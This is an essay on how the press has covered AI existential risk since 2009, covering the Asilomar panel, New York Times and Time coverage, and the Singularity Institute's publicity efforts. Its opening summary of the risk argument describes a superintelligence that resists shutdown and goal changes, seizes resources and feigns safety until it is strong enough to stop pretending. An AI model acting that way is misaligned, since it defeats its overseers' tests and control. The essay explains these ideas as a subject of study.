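# Media coverage of AI existential risk since 2009 and researchers' efforts to reach popular writers

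## The claim, the people who make it and how to judge a news story about it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea for decades before reporters took much notice. Since 2009 newspapers, magazines and broadcasters have covered it in waves. Some waves followed events in the AI industry, while researchers and campaigners deliberately prompted others through conferences, essays, open letters, surveys, books and, more recently, grants to newsrooms. These researchers and campaigners have often been unhappy with the resulting articles.

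Part of the trouble is that the argument has several steps, and a news story has room for about one.

### The argument

The usual starting point is I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (written in 1965, published in 1966), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so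 he was not predicting doom. Later writers mostly call Good's machine a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

How fast the explosion would go is an open question, even among people who worry about it. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes the machine better at finding further improvements, but the easy ones come first and later ones are harder. They give no date for the explosion, but they guess that the first pressure will be stronger, partly because there may be plenty of cheap hardware to run many copies of the crucial software at high speed by the time somebody writes it.

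The next step in the argument is that a system can be highly intelligent, meaning skilled at predicting and planning, whatever its goals are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Burden (2023) explains in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that such a system could make more paperclips by converting the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and more again by stopping anyone who tried to interfere. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown doesn't solve the problem, because the system can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to keep counting with ever more equipment. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the general point in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes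 to the goal, without a programmer having to add them.

This leads to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that an unsafe system might imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, in which case earlier tests would reveal nothing wrong. Extinction would then be a side effect, because people need energy, land and food, and a superintelligence that used all the available energy for something else would leave them without the means to live.

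The argument does not require the machine to hate people, be conscious or have a robot body. Yudkowsky and colleagues present their version under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" and treat robot rebellion as science fiction. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the example of engineers who build a hydroelectric dam on the site of an anthill, though they have nothing against ants. It also points out that a driverless car does a pedestrian the same damage whether or not it feels anything. A superintelligence would not need a robot body because it could outsmart markets and pay people over an internet connection.

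Critics can dispute any step of the argument. If improvements get harder quickly enough, machine intelligence will rise slowly instead of in an intelligence explosion, and people will have time to notice faults and fix them. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, do not obviously spend their lives maximising one quantity, and that nobody knows whether generally intelligent machines would. A reporter doesn't have to settle these disputes, but the claim is that extinction would follow if several conditions held, and an article that leaves out those conditions misreports it.

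### The organisations

Five organizations appear repeatedly in the coverage. The oldest is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the online *Timeline of AI safety*, its original mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it turned to reducing the danger from unfriendly AI only later. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, and it closed in 2024. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from the early 2010s and works on several possible causes of extinction, including AI.

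The Future of Life Institute, which started in 2014, campaigns more than the university centres and organised the best-known open letters. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is the newest of the five and collected the signatures for a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Few people were involved at first, and *Timeline of AI safety* lists two technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, as key funders of the early work.

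### Frame, accuracy and six checks

A frame is the choice of what a story is about, including its problem, cause, villain and remedy. One interview about superintelligence can lead to an article about reckless companies, about a clever man with an odd obsession, or about how such talk distracts from present harms, meaning the damage AI already does through discrimination, surveillance, fraud and job loss. All three articles might be accurate, in the sense that each one, including its headline, agrees with what the source said. Whether the source's forecast is right is a separate question, and nobody can check a forecast about extinction in advance.

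Much of the criticism of the coverage comes from the organisations that appear in it. The Future of Life Institute argues that fear sells, and that articles built on out-of-context quotations make experts seem to disagree more than they do. *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, which Conn (2016) wrote for the institute, is a rebuttal of two articles in the online magazine Slate. These complaints may well be fair, but a group that wants respectful coverage will notice articles that mock it sooner than articles that flatter it. Checks that anyone can run by comparing an article with its source's words are more reliable, and six of them are enough for every case from 2009 to 2026.

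1. Does the headline match the text? Editors usually write the headline, the reporter often doesn't, and many readers see nothing else. The writer of Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* found an even-handed letter of 2015 under alarming headlines at CNET and the BBC.
2. Does the article keep the probabilities and the conditions? "Could", "if" and "one in ten" are the first words to go when space is short.
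3. Does it keep the time horizon? The standard is the date the speaker gave at the time. When the Future of Life Institute wrote its page on myths, most people on record as worried guessed that superhuman AI was at least decades away. Many estimates have shortened since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and an older article is not at fault for that.
4. Does it state the speaker's expertise? A physicist and a machine-learning researcher may both be worth quoting, but readers should know which one they have.
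5. Is the mechanism right? If the source described indifference, a machine bent on revenge is a mistake. If the source was talking about terrorists who misuse AI, malice belongs in the story.
6. Does the picture fit? The Future of Life Institute complains of metal monsters with red eyes, and of robots carrying weapons above stories about software.

Suppose a philosopher who studies future technology tells a reporter, "If someone builds a machine far smarter than we are before anyone knows how to control one, I think there's a one in ten chance that it uses up what people need to live. I don't expect such a machine before 2050." The reporter puts the full quote in the second paragraph of the story, and an editor tries out headlines.

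The first is "Evil robots will wipe us out by 2050, scientist warns", above a still from *The Terminator*. It fails every test. The headline turns a conditional one-in-ten chance into a certainty, and "not before 2050" into "by 2050". It calls the philosopher a scientist and the indifferent machine evil, and it gives the machine a body, as does the picture. It also doesn't match the paragraph beneath it.

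"One in ten chance AI will wipe out humanity, says expert" is harder to fault, and probably more common for that reason. The number is right, but it applies only if somebody builds the machine before anyone can control it. If the philosopher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of that happening, the overall risk by this route is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent, and the headline figure is more than three times as high. The headline also doesn't give the expert's field or a date, and without a date a reader may well think of next year.

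The third attempt is "Superhuman AI unlikely before 2050, philosopher says", with a photograph of the philosopher. It agrees with the source. A headline can leave something out without being inaccurate if the text soon supplies it, as this one does. But the headline turns a story about a danger into a story about a long wait, and many readers will go away reassured. The six checks don't catch this change of frame. To catch it, a reader has to ask separately what the article presents as the problem, whom it blames and what remedy it proposes.

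### Before 2009

Magazines were writing about the fear of computers before Good made his argument. In October 1964, the year before Good wrote his paper, Gilbert Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, published in Fortune, that the computer was reviving the fear behind Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice. On this view, human arrogance causes the trouble, and no machine has to design other machines.

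The popular name came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and our existing models of the future stop working. People have used the word loosely ever since. In the abstract, Vinge predicts that the technology will exist within thirty years and that the human era will end shortly after. He is more careful in the body of the paper, where he writes that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, calls extinction one possibility, and spends a long paragraph on why the Singularity might never happen. For instance, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. An editor who worked from the abstract alone would fail the second check.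 Vinge also predicted that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" for a while yet.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wider public in books published in 1999 and 2005. He was mostly optimistic and expected people to become nearly immortal by merging with their machines. In the second book, he predicted that the Singularity would happen in 2045.

Kurzweil's optimism led to the biggest alarm of the period. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, ran into him in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 and came away worried. Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired cover story in April 2000, grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves out of control. It described two ways intelligent machines could lead to disaster without an intelligence explosion.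 The first came from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that Kurzweil had quoted, in which people hand over one decision after another until they depend on the machines too heavily to turn them off. The second came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Joy proposed giving up certain lines of research.

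John Markoff (2000), a technology reporter at The New York Times, wrote about the essay on 13 March, the day the magazine went on sale. His report covers Joy's expertise well, with a full account of his career, and quotes a doubter, Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who says people have made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there has been technology. Only one sentence is specifically about superintelligent machines. It correctly gives the mechanism as competition for resources but includes no date, although Joy had written that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful. Markoff organizes the article around the story of an insider breaking with his industry.

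That frame won the essay publicity. Wired's *Rants & Raves* (2000), the magazine's letters column, reported that The Times of London had relayed a comparison with Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. Wired was promoting itself, but it also printed some scathing letters. Jennifer Pournelle of the University of California observed that nobody could yet produce a word processor without bugs. Virginia Postrel's essay *Joy, to the World*, whose subtitle called Joy's piece a "childish manifesto", credited the magazine with a genius for publicity. Joy saw no "broad outpouring of concern" in the industry, according to an article that a reader signing as scot (2000) forwarded to the mailing list Nettime. By October the story had reached a local paper in New Jersey, where Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, offered readers a choice of two futures, "Star Trek or Terminator?"

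In the years that followed, some well-placed writers treated the Singularity as a kind of faith. Burden recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees, who was worried about human survival, compared belief in it to belief in the Rapture. A science writer interviewed Yudkowsky for the video site Bloggingheads.tv in 2008, and it went badly. He recalled the interview in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he listed Yudkowsky's views on machines and a geneticist's belief in the resurrection of Jesus as examples of smart people believing things he finds preposterous.

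Until then, the press had heard from a novelist, an inventor, a computer architect and a small institute with "Singularity" in its name. Markoff's July 2009 article in The New York Times was the first story in which leading AI researchers took up the question as a group. Counts of newspaper articles about AI rise from the same year.

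## The 2009 Asilomar meeting and the New York Times report on it

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an AI scientific society. He set up a panel of 25 people to consider where the field might lead in the long run. Under its terms of reference, still on AAAI's website, the panel was to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The terms list Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's Singularity, popular films and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as sources of those concerns.

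Horvitz told John Markoff of The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that AI researchers would have to make a public statement "sooner or later", because technology enthusiasts were getting louder and other people were very worried about intelligent machines. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, mention a sense of urgency among non-experts in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Their example is Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which was about to become a film. AI researchers also had their work to protect. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a memo on a later project, Horvitz asks how public anxiety about runaway machines might slow or stop valuable research. A professional society therefore has a reason to want calm, just as campaigners who warn about AI have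 a reason to want alarming coverage.

The panel's members were almost all established AI researchers, among them Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Kurzweil, Joy and Yudkowsky were not on it. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, a post on their blog about artificial moral agents, Wallach and Allen (2009) found it interesting that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. The members split into three groups, which covered the public's long-term fears, nearer problems, and ethics and law. After some months of emails and phone calls, they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

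Markoff dates the meeting 25 February 2009, while AAAI gives 21 and 22 February. AAAI is almost certainly right, because *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), New Scientist's report on the panel, places the meeting on a weekend, and 25 February was a Wednesday. The error is unimportant, but the meeting was private and Markoff had to reconstruct it afterwards.

The public had one earlier chance to hear about the panel's discussions. According to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), a conference programme entry, panel members presented highlights in a ballroom in Pasadena on 15 July. Markoff's article followed ten days later, and the interim report came out only in August, so Markoff can't have misread it. The report is the best written record of what the panel thought, but its authors finished it after the headlines had appeared and may have made it more soothing as a result.

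### What the panel concluded

Horvitz and Selman describe two popular expectations of AI, utopia and catastrophe, and call both radical. They report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that had looked at these fears suggested telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable.

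They don't say how low the likelihood is, or give the explanation that the group wanted scientists to share. They attribute the worry to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers, and describe the catastrophe as the robot revolt of novels and films. They don't mention the argument that an indifferent machine might use up what people need. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and to find out how likely its different versions were. That request is sensible, but odd alongside a finding that the likelihood is low. The panelists agreed more about studying how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, so that these systems produce fewer surprises.

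The word "overall" also hides a good deal of disagreement. David McAllester, who chaired the group on long-term fears, discussed the subject with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Fortnow (2009) recounts in *The Singularity* that McAllester thought computers would definitely outthink humans eventually, and that it could happen within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself repeatedly. Fortnow himself thought it would never happen. Horvitz and Selman's report gives no hint of McAllester's view.

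### What The New York Times printed

Markoff's article is dated Saturday 25 July, and Fortnow saw it on the front page that Sunday. The article differs from the interim report most in mood and emphasis.

| Subject | Horvitz and Selman | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Optimism about its influence; many AI scientists find the pace "somewhat disappointing" | Scientists are "impressed and alarmed" |
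| Superintelligence | Overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control | The group "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences |
| Limits on research | None proposed; several kinds of extra research recommended | The group is debating them |
| Jobs | Not mentioned | A legitimate concern, as machines take over more kinds of work |
| Crime | Possible in future; no known cases | A focus of particular attention |
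| Autonomous weapons | Targeting appears as one example of a high-stakes decision | Robots that kill autonomously are here or will be soon |

The rows on jobs and weapons don't show that Markoff got anything wrong, because the terms of reference included socioeconomic issues, the interim report is short, and members may well have discussed both subjects. The row on limits matters more, because those limits appear in the article's second paragraph, in the sentence other outlets copied. The terms of reference mention guidelines for research, and Horvitz told Markoff that some work might belong in a high-security laboratory. But the only constraints mentioned in the terms of reference are on the behaviour of autonomous systems, and nobody on the panel had stopped an experiment.

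The choice of venue probably encouraged the misunderstanding. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments that they had voluntarily halted. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes how people have since held up that meeting as a model of scientists governing themselves. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for this symbolism, but mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". After newspaper readers had already seen the comparison, they published an explanation that it extended only to social responsibility, since the biologists had faced an urgent problem while AI was advancing gradually.

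The headline, "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", fails the first of the six checks. The worries in the article are about criminals, jobs and weapons, and none of these requires a machine cleverer than people. Markoff reports in the sixth paragraph that the scientists generally discounted the one danger that does require such a machine. An editor could defend the headline by pointing to "may", or to the speech software in the article that might pass for a human, but hardly anyone would read it that way. "A.I. Researchers Fear Crime and Job Losses, Not Superintelligence" would have matched the text, though it would have been less likely to make the front page.

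The article covers probabilities and conditions only partly. "Generally discounted" is a fair summary, but "highly centralized superintelligences" is a strange phrase, and Good's machine need not be centralised. Markoff explains the intelligence explosion seven paragraphs later, where he contrasts Joy, who finds the idea unnerving, with Kurzweil, who welcomes it. He doesn't mention the panel's own scepticism there, where it would have been most useful.

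The Times article also gives no time horizon, apart from a remark that the scientists thought we were "a long way from Hal", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Panel members had been more specific in Pasadena. According to Campbell, they agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, but their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years, which shows how little anyone knew.

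Markoff is careful about expertise, as he was with Joy in 2000, though he quotes only two of the 25 members. One is Mitchell, who says he arrived thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, and that the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the collection of personal data. The quotation doesn't show that he had come to agree with Joy and Kurzweil.

The article never explains how a smarter machine would do harm, so it makes no mistake about the mechanism. It presents Good's idea correctly, alongside drones, computer worms and medical software that simulates empathy. One photograph shows a Predator drone, which suits the passage on weapons. The other shows a robot that can plug itself in to recharge, with the caption "Servant now, master later?" The robot is real and the article mentions it, but the caption doesn't fit the article.

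The report's faults are mostly in the headline, the caption and the opening. An editor probably wrote the headline and caption, but Markoff presumably wrote the opening.

But superintelligence was already a subject of the meeting, and Markoff didn't introduce it. A blog post, *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), guessed that he had found Good's idea on Wikipedia. A commenter who appears to be Markoff replied that it came from his interview with Horvitz. Horvitz, who wanted to calm fears about runaway machines, gave him the history of the idea. The same blogger thought the panel's terms of reference were more ambitious than the article had suggested. AAAI apparently doesn't resent the article, since its page on the panel links to it.

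### The story in other hands

New Scientist reported the panel's views most fully. Campbell's article opens with an invasion led by intelligent machines, but then says that most members doubted there would be an intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future, because no existing project looked likely to produce a system that could improve itself. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries," Dietterich told him. However, Campbell describes the panel as including ethical and legal scholars, which is hard to reconcile with its membership. Horvitz and Selman call the panelists leading AI researchers, and list bringing in ethicists and legal scholars as worthwhile.

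*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, a summary by the reader Strudelkugel on the technology discussion site Slashdot, quotes the two alarming sentences near the top of the article and a remark by Horvitz about religion, but leaves out the sentence in which the scientists discount superintelligence. The summary drew 652 comments. Many were jokes about films. One reader pointed out that Joy had covered the subject in 2000, and another complained that films always give machines human motives. A third asked whether people who exterminate the rodents in their house call it a war, which is closer to the argument from indifference than anything in the newspaper article.

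Kurzweil's news site reduced the New York Times article to its sentence about alarm and limits on research. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald ran a version of the same story and put robots into the headline, *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* called the original headline "ominous", although its own was ominous too. It also quoted the investor Chris Dixon, who said the AI researchers he knew were embarrassed by the lack of progress. Dixon had not been at Asilomar, but his comment was closer to the interim report than the New York Times article's opening was.

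The British version was the most sensational. In *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, a Times Online story, Arlidge (2009) reported that scientists were so worried that they had held a "secret meeting" about limiting their research, but also that they had presented their findings at a conference in Pasadena. Arlidge wrote that they feared the *Terminator* films could come true and, further down, that they dismissed the Singularity as fanciful. This conveyed the panel's doubt more bluntly than Markoff's report did, but it had little effect under that headline.

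Arlidge describes a possible crime as one already happening, writing that the new viruses "are helping criminals to steal people's identities". Campbell writes only that identity thieves "might feasibly" plant a virus that learns to impersonate a phone's owner, and Horvitz and Selman write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used advances in AI for malevolent purposes. The panel hoped to redirect attention to short-term dangers such as this one, but the reporting exaggerated it too, so scientists who steer reporters away from superintelligence won't necessarily get more careful articles.

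### The Rapture and Paul Berg's advice

In the remark that Slashdot copied from The New York Times, Horvitz explained why the Singularity had caught on. He said that technologists "are replacing religion" and that their ideas had some of the same appeal as the Rapture, the belief, common among American evangelicals, that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven at the end of time. The comparison is a reasonable description of Kurzweil's hopes for near-immortality, but it has little bearing on Good's argument, which could be right or wrong whatever its admirers are like.

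The comparison was also far more quotable than anything the panel said about privacy or liability law. Strudelkugel called it "the money quote", and Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, picked it out together with the paragraphs on the intelligence explosion. A scientist who wants a story about privacy would do better to save the most quotable line for that subject. Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should give the reporter reasons, which readers can evaluate, rather than a comparison, which they can only enjoy or take offence at.

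Markoff also spoke to Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who had organised the 1975 meeting. Berg advised scientists to engage the public before "the sides become entrenched", as they had over genetically modified food. Some of the fears in the 1970s concerned Berg's own experiments with a virus that causes tumours in rodents. He recalled in a 2008 essay that scientists, rather than politicians or journalists, had raised the alarm. *Money and murder* (2025) reports that about 150 people attended the 1975 meeting, including 16 journalists.

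Even that didn't prevent conflict. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes an angry struggle after the meeting, with hearings, draft laws, attempts to ban the experiments in court, and half a decade of recriminations before relations recovered. Talking to the public early can't guarantee agreement, but it lets people hear the scientists' reasons before they take sides.

The AI panel followed about half of this advice. It took up the subject years before the public was much concerned, but it met in private, and its written summary came out after newspapers had reported on the meeting. A summary released on the day of the Pasadena briefing, with the range of dates, McAllester's disagreement and the reasons for the majority's doubt, would have given reporters something to check their articles against. It would also have been less reassuring than the message the group proposed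 to spread. Berg's advice is about when to speak, and it works badly if scientists speak early only to tell people not to worry.

AAAI's page has the chairs' interim report and the slides from Pasadena, but no final report. The panel led to a study of AI at Stanford, which Horvitz proposed in 2014 and which is meant to run for a hundred years. His memo for the study lists loss of control as one of 18 topics. In it, Horvitz no longer calls that outcome unlikely, but asks whether it is possible and how it might come about. He writes that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted", because research could show that the feared outcome is infeasible or find ways to make it less likely. He also asks how popular media contribute to fears of superintelligence, and he later looked for evidence in decades of New York Times articles.

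## The first attempts to win popular articles, 2009 to 2013

Unlike the researchers who met at Asilomar, who wanted to calm the public, the Singularity Institute wanted the public to take notice. It had nobody on the Asilomar panel. It was a small nonprofit with little academic standing and few ways to attract attention, and its own supporters worried about its image. After Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011, one of them asked him, in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, whether having a director who had so recently been an intern would hurt the institute's status. Muehlhauser wasn't concerned, though he admitted he had gone from unpaid visiting fellow to the top job very quickly.

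The institute did have one thing that reporters would travel to see, which was a conference.

### Reporters at the Singularity Summit

Kurzweil had helped to found the Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute held every year. Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, was one of the organisers from 2009 to 2012, according to LessWrong's entry *Michael Anissimov*. In a letter that opens the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), its president, Michael Vassar, put attendance at about 1,000 and named Time, NPR, Scientific American, Forbes, Wired and The New York Times among the outlets that had covered the event. The Summit was beginning to make a profit.

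The Singularity Summit made money by offering something for everyone interested in the future. The programme for August 2010, in San Francisco, included computer scientists, a professor of emergency medicine, an expert on the minds of grey parrots and the magician James Randi. People handed out pamphlets promoting floating cities, and an android chatted with visitors in a corner. A reporter could cover the event fairly and give the danger from AI only one paragraph.

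The speakers' appearance also gave writers material. Scientific American (2010) described the philosopher David Chalmers on stage at the New York Summit, in a black leather coat and with the hair and beard of a heavy-metal fan, considering whether a person copied into a computer would still be the same person. "He was not, in fact, insane," the writer assured readers, and then listed his university posts as proof. Those posts satisfy the check on expertise, but by using them this way the writer implies that the subject is mad unless someone vouches for it. The institute, by contrast, counted Chalmers among the Summit speakers who had gone on to produce important work on its central problem.

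Some of the writers came to mock the meetings. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal sceptical of such technology, ran a live blog from the same New York meeting, and the blogger skipped the first talks of the second day to spare his sanity. John Horgan, the science writer whose interview with Yudkowsky had gone badly, had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* he called that summit "a revival meeting for the faithful". Both were writing mainly about Kurzweil's promises, but the institute presented its warnings at the same meetings and also under the Singularity name.

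### Time puts the Singularity on its cover

In February 2011, the subject reached the cover of Time with a long story by Lev Grossman. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* called it the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far. The other, weaker example was the December 2009 cover of GQ, which promised that things were about to "get really freaky" beneath a picture of the singer Rihanna.

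Grossman built the story around Kurzweil, who had shown a home-made computer on television in 1965. He described Kurzweil's curves of computing power, his date of 2045 for the Singularity, his 200 pills and supplements a day, and an experiment in which ageing mice had grown younger. Grossman raises the danger twice, first in a list of possibilities, where the computers might "turn on humanity and annihilate us", and again in a single paragraph in which Kurzweil concedes that nobody can know what a highly advanced AI would choose to do. He handles the subject well in that paragraph, mentioning competition for resources and the institute's aim of making AI friendly, and calling it a basic Darwinian error to introduce a superior life-form into one's own biosphere.

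But Grossman also quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion, and he put a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make". That left out Good's condition about keeping the machine under control, the problem the institute existed to solve. Grossman then quoted the confident prediction in Vinge's abstract without the paper's doubts.

Editors evidently exaggerate hopes as readily as fears. The cover line, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", plainly fails the first two checks. In the article, 2045 is Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, and he hopes immortality will be available to people who live that long. Time's contents page also stated without qualification that "we're fast approaching the moment when humans and machines merge", a claim Grossman had introduced with a "maybe".

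Grossman also covered the critics. He reported that many people thought the Singularity was nonsense or a Silicon Valley version of the Rapture, and he quoted the biologist Dennis Bray on how much more complicated a cell is than a circuit. Most of this criticism concerns whether a computer can be truly intelligent, so it stays within Kurzweil's framing and would leave a reader wondering whether such a machine could be built rather than whether it would be safe.

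It is unclear who first proposed the story. Grossman could take much of his descriptive detail from the Summit, but Kurzweil was the subject of two new documentaries and gave 60 public lectures a year, so he had little need for the institute to find him a reporter. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* dropped the profile's optimism and reduced the piece to five predictions, under a line about our species becoming obsolete by 2045.

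The institute made what use it could of this coverage. In *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), an appeal to donors, it pointed out that it had been thinking about safe AI long before the Singularity appeared on the cover of Time. It also quoted the Slate journalist Torie Bosch, who wanted people to move on from jokes about the robot apocalypse.

### The media plan of August 2011

The institute's strategic plan, published that August, contains its most explicit statement about the press, a proposal to "target media opportunities like NPR's All Things Considered, Gizmodo, and some documentary crews". This is the eighth of nine items under the second of three strategies, below recruiting volunteers and improving the website. It includes no names of writers, no story to offer them and no date. The lack of detail suggests that the institute did not seriously expect newspapers to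 carry its argument.

All Things Considered, public radio's evening news programme, had broadcast a segment about the institute seven months earlier. The institute may have wanted another, or it may have named the programme in its plan as an example of the kind of coverage it liked. A reader signing as arundelo (2011) shared the January segment on LessWrong in *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*. LessWrong was a discussion site about rationality that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing, and the institute was using it to find recruits and donors. Listeners there were fairly pleased. They thought the programme took the danger more seriously than earlier reports had, even though it opened with HAL 9000 and quoted *The Terminator* just before saying that people at the institute hated it when anyone did that.

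Yudkowsky's one quotation, which included the phrase "intergalactic civilization", bothered them. One listener winced because it sounded like science fiction. Another replied that almost nobody would care about an academic treatment of the subject, but plenty of people would keep reading about a superhuman AI destroying an intergalactic civilization. He added that a charity hoping to win over academics should not have put "Singularity" in its name. Someone else suggested presenting the work as protection against dangerous technology, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A fourth thought the public should hear about mass unemployment first and the end of the world later, and had tried without success to steer the discussion on NPR's website that way.

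These suggestions are reasonable, but they contradict one another because the people making them had different audiences in mind, and a phrase that keeps radio listeners interested may put off computer scientists.

The institute also quoted selectively. Vassar's letter quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written in The New York Times that ideas about the Singularity were "guiding principles, not just amusements" for influential technologists. In the letter this reads as a tribute to the movement's importance, but Lanier's essay, *The First Church of Robotics*, attacked those ideas as a new religion.

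Two other pieces from 2011 show how much depended on the format. In one, the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky at length online. Baez initiated the interview because he was moving from pure mathematics to more practical problems and wanted to hear from somebody who had chosen an unusual one. They talked mainly about risk, and Yudkowsky had space to explain points such as why it is a mistake to ask what AIs will want, as if they all belonged to one foreign tribe. He could also discuss a theorem in logic that made it hard to see how a self-modifying machine could trust its own proofs, which a magazine editor would have cut. Because nobody had to compress the argument, it was published in full, for readers who were already prepared to work at it.

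In December, Businessweek ran a feature on the institute and its friends. It was largely respectful of their work, but it first introduced the Singularity as a "nerd rapture" in which the machines might enslave people, get bored and grind them to pulp. The institute had not argued that machines would act out of boredom, which is a human motive. Some readers on LessWrong called the passage deceptive, while others thought the feature was among the best mainstream articles yet published on existential risk.

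### Can publicity make things worse?

In August 2010, the month of the San Francisco Summit, a graduate student in pure mathematics argued on LessWrong that attention to existential risk might not help. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) says that when listeners hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the speaker and of whatever else the speaker supports. If the speaker is known for talking about existential risk, listeners become less willing to think about it. The student added that people who never heard the original claim also avoid the subject, because they notice its bad reputation and don't want to be mistaken for believers.

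Neither effect depends on whether the claim is true. The student's example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take over responsibility "for seeing the planet through to safety", and that he knew of nobody else who could do certain parts of the job. Even if this was correct, outsiders could not check it, and to them it sounded like a bid for status. The student knew many clever people who had heard of Yudkowsky, and most did not find him credible.

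The student concluded that donating to the institute would, on balance, increase the risk of extinction, and advised supporters to withhold their money until the institute required its staff to take more care. A reader of the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, raised a similar possibility that month when he asked what would happen if a charity in this field ended up causing the end of life (GiveWell 2010).

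Carl Shulman, a researcher who had written with Yudkowsky, accepted part of the argument. According to the student, Shulman thought the institute had done the cause some harm but had improved how people thought about existential risk overall. Neither of them had figures for the harm or the benefit. The student relied on acquaintances in mathematics departments, who are unusually hard to impress with unproved claims. Shulman could point to people the institute had drawn in, but those were the people he was most likely to meet. The student replied that even if Shulman was right, donors would do better to make their gifts conditional.

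Vassar took a different view, as the student understood it after an exchange of letters. He thought that anyone put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be of use. The student did not find this credible, but admitted that he or she might have misunderstood and invited Vassar to correct the account in public. As reported, the argument is poor, because listeners with no time to examine a theory of machine intelligence have to judge it partly by its advocates, and it is rational for them to be wary of an advocate who appears to consider himself irreplaceable.

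Vassar did care about expert opinion in general. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in early 2011 and published his notes (Karnofsky 2011). The first activity the staff described was Vassar's plan for a panel of recognised experts to sort out the research on popular, badly understood subjects such as diet.

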